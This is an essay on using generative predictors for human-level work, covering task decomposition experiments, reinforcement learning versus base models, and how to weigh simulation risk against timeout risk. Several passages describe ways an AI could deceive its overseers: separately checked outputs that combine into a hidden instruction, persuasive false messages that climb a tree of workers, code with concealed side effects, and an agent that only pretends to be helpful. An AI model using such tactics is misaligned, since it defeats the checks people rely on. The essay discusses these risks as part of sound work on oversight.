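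With a text predictor, nobody has to learn calculus in a day, because the prompt can describe a mathematician who learned it years ago. Current models can also read a whole textbook before they answer. The problem returns for concepts that nobody has yet. If later steps depend on a new theory that takes months to master, no author in the training data has mastered it, and a prompt containing a full textbook on it would be strong evidence of a very unusual author. So Yudkowsky's challenge is strongest when the work needs a large new theory, and alignment research may well need one.

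### Wentworth's argument from ordinary work

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that we already know people are bad at splitting intellectual work, because companies try to do it every day. For example, a business owner and a lawyer working together usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. Wentworth had seen the same thing in product design, where a designer who could also write code did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. Firms would pay a lot for a general solution to this problem, but none exists.

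Another engineer, drawing on experience with design teams, agreed. Ten people can build something that none of them could build alone, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, and only someone who knows about both will notice. The engineer expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail completely.

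Wentworth accepts that many tasks split well, as assembly lines show. But he doubts that people could split every subproblem they would meet in alignment research without missing something crucial.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about splitting, thinks that companies are a poor guide for several reasons:

- Staff often care about things other than the organisation's goals, while copies of one model could all simply be trying to do the task.
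- If one model fills every role, the designers have to work out a good procedure only once. A company has to train each employee in it.
- If each copy can consult two others, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use methods unavailable to any real company.
- Large organisations attract outside rules that a tree of copies would probably escape.

Wei Dai added that economists' explanations of waste in organisations nearly all assume that members have different interests. In those theories, most of the waste would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

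Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone else described a shared house where, during the pandemic, the residents spent hours each week negotiating what was safe, then replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of infection risk. They trusted each other completely, but the charge helped because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else. Wentworth also pointed out that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, so expecting an enormous one to work better requires a special argument.

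Wentworth accepted the point about designing a procedure once and reusing it, and expected a small team of copies of one person to do much better than that person alone. The remaining disagreement is about very large trees in which each member sees very little. Wentworth's examples are strong evidence against splitting design work into tiny pieces, but weaker evidence against splitting it into a few large steps, each with an author who has read all the relevant material. Current models make such large steps possible.

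### Ought's relay

In late 2018, Ought tested how people solve problems when each person has only a few minutes. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles that require both mathematics and code. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

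The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It failed at least partly because one line of code contained a mistake that was still there at the end. The program had become too large for anyone to understand it and find the mistake in ten minutes.

One participant recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that made sense on its own. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number was prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

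Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone on these puzzles, and it had not compared the two methods rigorously. Goldhaber later added that the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. Time was also short. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. Some of those might have remained unsolved even if one person had used all the time.

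Wentworth reads the result as a clear failure. A participant told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that a puzzle was usually solved when one person, supposedly often the same one, ignored the notes and did the whole thing in a single turn. If that account is right, even the successes are poor evidence that splitting problems works.

Before anyone played, Shah predicted that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person to solve one of the harder puzzles. Shah would have been much more optimistic if each turn had lasted 30 minutes, and thought players could have done significantly better by agreeing on a good procedure in advance. Shah also remembered Ought deliberately choosing hard cases to find where the method failed.

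Since Wentworth and Shah both expected the relay to go badly, the result gives little reason to prefer one view over the other. It does show that people need a lot of time to catch up on someone else's work. A predictor would need much less, because a model reads ten pages in seconds. The undetected bug is more relevant to predictors, because a model given a long program and one small task may also do the task without checking the rest.

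The relay also differed from a tree because it was one long chain and every player saw the original puzzle. Ought moved on to trees in 2019.

### Crowds against chess champions

A famous chess game shows what a very large group can do when everyone sees the whole problem. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played more than 50,000 people over the internet. They had a day to vote on each move, and Kasparov then had a day to reply. Four young players advised the voters, who also discussed the game at length on a forum, and some voters used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

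In 2025, about 143,000 people on Chess.com played as a team against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. They voted on each move and had up to a day to decide. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. After six weeks and 32 moves, the crowd forced a draw.

Most of the voters would have lost quickly to either champion, so the crowds played far above their typical member. But they lost one game and drew the other, which doesn't show that a crowd can outperform the best individual. The games also didn't test splitting, because voters could study the whole position and strong players could persuade the rest. The crowds probably did well by finding and spreading their members' best ideas, which the relay made very difficult. A user can copy this by having several predicted authors analyse the same full problem,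 then passing a few of their ideas to another author.

### Whether trustworthy steps make a trustworthy whole

If splitting does produce something better than people could have written, the user has to decide whether to rely on it, possibly without being able to judge it directly. One mark of a good split, according to CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, is that the partial answers combine into a coherent whole. But a coherent whole can still be wrong, even if nobody can find fault with any of its parts.

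Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim was rejected if any step seemed invalid.

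| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| Separate steps of an argument with smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

Rejecting everything would have been right about half the time. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, to limit how many false claims got through. With other cut-offs, the accuracy of the full arguments fell as low as 55%. The gap between the last two rows could also be due to chance. The method worked to some extent but was far from reliable.

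With one choice of cut-offs, false claims got through in 9 of the 49 arguments, and in 8 of those the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. In one of these, the false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Together they seem to prove the larger claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because no quotation shows that something is absent.

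In other cases, the quotations were accurate but misleading. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school. A judge who saw only those quotations might reasonably believe such a claim, even though details scattered through the review made clear that the activists were older.

Small errors can also compound even when each is within a normal margin. Suppose a cost estimate multiplies ten quantities, and a slightly pessimistic author sets each one 10% too high. Any reviewer would accept each figure, but the final estimate is about 2.6 times the correct value. Voting doesn't help if every sample has the same bias. To find the problem, someone has to compare the result with a separate estimate.

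Deliberate deception can be invisible when each part is checked alone. Suppose one step outputs the digits 807226 and another outputs 517933. If both lists come from a suitable random procedure, no test of either one alone could reveal anything, but adding them digit by digit and dropping the tens gives 314159. In the same way, two harmless-looking pieces of a program could together hide an instruction. Honest human authors would have no reason to do this, and separate steps could do it only if something coordinated them, such as a plan from a manipulative author or several copies of that author reasoning alike. This is another reason to read the plan carefully and keep the natural probability of every step high.

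Wentworth describes a problem that can arise without bad intentions. A worker deep in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, the next worker passes it on. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top, whether or not they are true. A user can largely prevent this by restricting what each step may return, for example to "yes", "no" or "unclear", which leaves no room for an urgent message. But such tight limits also exclude the unexpected ideas that might have made the combined result better than human work.

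Testing the finished product helps only with the properties the test covers. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. A tester can easily check that the program solves the cube, but would find it much harder to check that it does nothing else. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because the programmer wouldn't have added the signals. An imitation that only looks human to other people doesn't give this protection. Christiano agreed, and didn't expect perfect imitation to be possible. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer could inspect how a weaker model had produced its answer.

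In the comments on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Oliver Habryka doubted that most people would remain safe if they became much more powerful, and thought they would probably destroy themselves by accident. Even if we could perfectly predict a decent person's ten-minute answers, we wouldn't know how a million of those answers would work as a single decision-maker.

How much this matters depends on the type of result. If the steps produce a formal proof, a proof checker can test every line and how the lines fit together, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the steps. The user still needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. If the steps produce a verdict on a film review or a medical trial, someone can read the whole source and compare it with the verdict. A user can also split the same problem in two different ways and investigate any disagreement between the results.

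No proof checker or source can settle whether a plan for supervising powerful AI is sound. Experts can judge the plan as they would a colleague's if it is simple enough for them to understand, but if it contains an insight that no group of people would have reached, they may be unable to tell it from a convincing mistake.

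## What the limit costs, and when to drop it

A user who asks only for human-level work pays for it in several ways:

- Any ability the model has above the human ceiling goes unused.
- Splitting a problem takes more calls, such as 60 instead of one for the placebo question.
- Someone has to design the splits. At one working day per problem, a person would need about 16 years to split 4,000 problems.
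- The work takes longer, and other people may build dangerous AI in the meantime.

Hubinger and colleagues also mention that a model predicting a helpful human will claim to be human when a customer asks, which is awkward for a commercial product. They suggest that a second model could rewrite its answers as if an AI were speaking, which stays within the limit because a person could do that job too.

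### The 2023 case for accepting the cost

Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the limit would eventually become too restrictive, but hoped it would stay practical for long enough. They thought the first models able to transform the world might not need capabilities above max human, and that people could use those models to work out how to align the stronger ones that followed.

Even fairly modest requests could be valuable. For example, a model could be asked to predict the work of one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers get much more done on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of best days could speed up the work considerably.

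Their case also depends on how models get their abilities. In 2023, training on text used the vast majority of the computing power, and they guessed that later training mostly brought out abilities a model already had. They also expected predictors to match agents below max human, because a predictor can produce a long-term plan by predicting a person who plans.

As of late 2026, developers train their strongest systems further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Such systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so in that field they are far better than the median human and may be better than the best human. The 2023 argument could still hold for alignment research, because much of that work has no answer a program can check, which probably gives reinforcement learning less usable feedback.

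### What a human ceiling might have forgone

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, without anyone splitting most of the problems by hand.

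A user who kept to the human ceiling would have missed some of these results, but it is hard to tell how many. Mathematicians often solve lesser-known open problems, so a paper that solves one is fairly ordinary. Solutions to famous problems are rarer. Suppose people have a 1 in 50 chance of solving one in a given year, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 that there is no manipulative AI. By the risk formula, a request for that year's solution would produce a natural output only 66% of the time.

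It is also unclear whether people could have found the results. Most open problems have never had nearly as much attention as max human allows for. But that day OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which experts had worked on for years. The conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that one of these experts, Dana Moshkovitz, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. People also invent new constructions, so this doesn't prove that the result was beyond them. Nobody can run a clean test now, because the answers are public.

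A plain predictor might not have produced these proofs whatever the prompt, in which case the limit would have taken nothing from its user. So part of the loss that seems to come from the limit comes from using a model without reinforcement learning.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Several groups have compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The comparisons mostly use mathematics problems that strong students can solve, which are well below the limit of human ability.

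Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models on a single attempt. But when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts at a problem and needed only one right answer, the base models overtook them. With 128 attempts, one 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in a test set than its reinforcement learning version.

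Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent without teaching new ways of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, all of which the base model solved when given up to 64 attempts.

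*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
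| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

These figures overstate the base model's usefulness, because a user with 256 answers still has to find the right one. When Zhang and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, the base model was right on about 17% of the problems and the trained model on 26%. In the same run, a single answer from the trained model was right 19% of the time. So without a way to check answers, 16 calls to the base model gave slightly less accurate results than one call to the trained model. A user who can check answers can keep the rare good one, but selecting answers this way can raise simulation risk, as an ambitious prompt does.

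Reinforcement learning may also add more than these comparisons show. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, as Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

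The amount of training also matters. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working. None of 90 training runs learned to switch tools in time when the training text showed players doing so in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 rate learned to switch.

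When a study finds that reinforcement learning "can't" teach something, the experiment may simply have been too short. Large companies can afford much longer training than the academic groups behind such findings, so the results on small models probably understate how much is lost by not using reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a current consensus that success depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

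### Getting more out of a base model

Better sampling can recover some of the difference without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, favour answers to which the base model gives a high probability as a whole. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. It keeps either the old version or the new one, strongly favouring the likelier one. After several rewrites, it moves on to the next part.

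Choosing the most likely complete answer differs from choosing the most likely word at each step. Suppose only one good answer starts with word A, with a probability of 0.40, and two start with word B, with probabilities of 0.25 each. B is the more likely first word, but the most likely complete answer starts with A.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, one base model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with this method, and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the method did slightly better than the trained model (57.3% against 53.7%). However, a simple setting that makes likely words even more likely raised the mathematics score to 69.0% on its own, so the elaborate part of the method contributed less than a quarter of the gain.

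Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as a normal answer. This multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so at the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as a normal answer of that length. Newer versions are much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times.

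But the method may not help with harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on the AIME, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Raising the probability of each answer to a power may also affect simulation risk, even though the prompt asks for nothing unusual. Suppose 1% of a predictor's answers imitate an AI, and the human-style answers come in 1,000 times as many versions, all equally likely. Each AI-style version is then about ten times as likely as each human-style one. Karan and Du use the fourth power, which would increase the share of AI-style answers from 1% to 91%. If both kinds had the same number of versions, that share would instead fall to about one in 100 million.

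Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth. AI text may well be less varied than human text. Zhang and colleagues compared sets of 16 answers to the same problem and counted an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model, but only 3.2 from the trained one.

### When the model is no longer a predictor

A modest request makes a human author likely only if the model predicts what would follow the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues see two possibilities for a model after reinforcement learning. It may still be a predictor that behaves as if every prompt contained extra evidence, such as that the author is very helpful. Or it may have become an agent with its own goal, in which case a more careful prompt gives no reason to expect it to stop pursuing that goal.

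Even if the model is still a predictor, its developers may not know what the extra evidence is. Rewards for helpfulness fit "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

A predictor could become an agent because predicting people, who pursue goals, requires some machinery for pursuing goals. Further training could turn that machinery into the part that chooses the model's own output. The wanted behaviour might also be so complicated to describe precisely that training more easily produces an agent with a simple goal, which works out what its trainers want and complies. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that models remain predictors after further training. They expected that mixing ordinary text prediction into that training, or penalising large changes, would help.

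Reinforcement learning can leave most of a small model's word choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues generated text with a base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. These results only weakly support the idea that the trained model is a predictor with extra evidence, since an agent that started out as a predictor could also keep most of its wording.

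With today's assistants, the limit mostly loses its original purpose, because the user already knows that an AI is writing, however modest the request. Asking for human-level work can still make sense because people find it easier to check. That is a different safeguard, though, and it allows much more ambitious requests wherever the checks are good.

### Running out of time

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares simulation risk with timeout risk, the chance that someone else builds dangerous AI before the work is finished. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is:

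(1 − timeout risk) × (1 − simulation risk)

Suppose timeout risk is 60% and simulation risk is 1%, which gives a 39.6% chance of success. If bolder requests cut timeout risk to 40% but raise simulation risk to 11%, the chance rises to 53.4%. The bolder requests would be worth making as long as simulation risk stayed below 34%. For someone whose timeout risk is only 2%, raising simulation risk to 11% would lower the chance of success from 97% to 89%, even if it removed the timeout risk completely.

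Each point of risk moved from the larger danger to the smaller one therefore helps until the two are equal. Lucassen and Hubinger wrote this in 2022, when the alternative to a predictor was mostly unaided human work. Today the alternative is often an assistant trained with reinforcement learning. If the assistant can do the job this week and its user has good ways to check the result, a bold request to a predictor saves hardly any time, so there is little reason to accept the simulation risk. The dangers of using the assistant also belong in the comparison.

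### Less careful users

Hubinger and colleagues point out that trying a new prompt costs far less than training a new model, so other teams with the same model could easily make the requests that a careful team avoids. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire.

How much the limit matters depends on how far the harm spreads. Suppose one manipulative output anywhere is a disaster for everyone, and other people make 10,000 requests with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. The chance of disaster is already 63%. If a careful user drops the limit and makes 100 requests at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, it rises to 67%. In that case, one user keeping to the limit protects the world very little, and that user would do more good by persuading others to adopt it or by quickly producing something that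 makes everyone safer.

If a manipulative output mainly harms the people who read it and act on it, the limit protects anyone who follows it, even if others don't. This seems the more realistic assumption for current models, and under it, other people ignoring the limit is a poor reason to drop it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Computer-checked proofs may be the best case for exceeding the limit, because the user doesn't have to trust a proof's author as long as the checker works correctly.

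Hubinger and colleagues considered this in 2023 and doubted that it would work. They argued that we know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs we want from a powerful AI, and that any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if people also see the output. Even a correct proof would be a disaster if it came with a manipulative introduction, under their worst-case assumption about reading hostile text.

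The first objection is now much weaker in mathematics. About 45% of the papers OpenAI posted in October came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). Lean is a widely used proof checker. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that a checker catches in any step it covers. The objection remains strong outside mathematics, where even a proof that a system is safe can mislead people if it defines safety badly.

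The second objection still applies, but a user can reduce the danger:

1. Write the theorem in the checker's language before asking for a proof, and have another person confirm that it means what it should.
2. Run the checker on a computer without network access.
3. Reject any proof that adds assumptions or changes the checker's settings.
4. Let people see only whether the proof passed, and discard any explanation that came with it.

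With these precautions, it seems reasonable to ask for a proof that no person could have written. If the proof passes, the user knows that the theorem is true, and it hardly matters who wrote the proof. But most mathematicians will want to understand the proof, since a bare "yes" teaches them little. They would then have to give up the fourth precaution and rely on the author being harmless. Some true theorems are also dangerous to act on or publish, such as one that shows how to break a widely used code.

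### Keeping, loosening or abandoning the limit

Keep the limit if most of these are true:

- The model is a base model, or there is good evidence that it still behaves like one.
- Only a human reader can judge the result, as with advice on how to supervise AI.
- People could do the work, and it splits into steps without long chains of new results.
- A delay would cost little.

Loosen it for a particular request if one of these is true:

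- A program can check everything that matters about the result, and people wrote the statement it checks.
- The request removes much more timeout risk than it adds in simulation risk, even on a pessimistic estimate, and no safer tool would save the same time.

Abandon it as the main safeguard if either of these is true:

- The model is an assistant or agent that may no longer be a predictor. Its user needs other protection, such as safety tests, monitoring and independent checks of its work.
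- The job needs more than any group of people could do, and no program can check the result. A predictor is then the wrong tool, and a cleverer prompt won't fix that.
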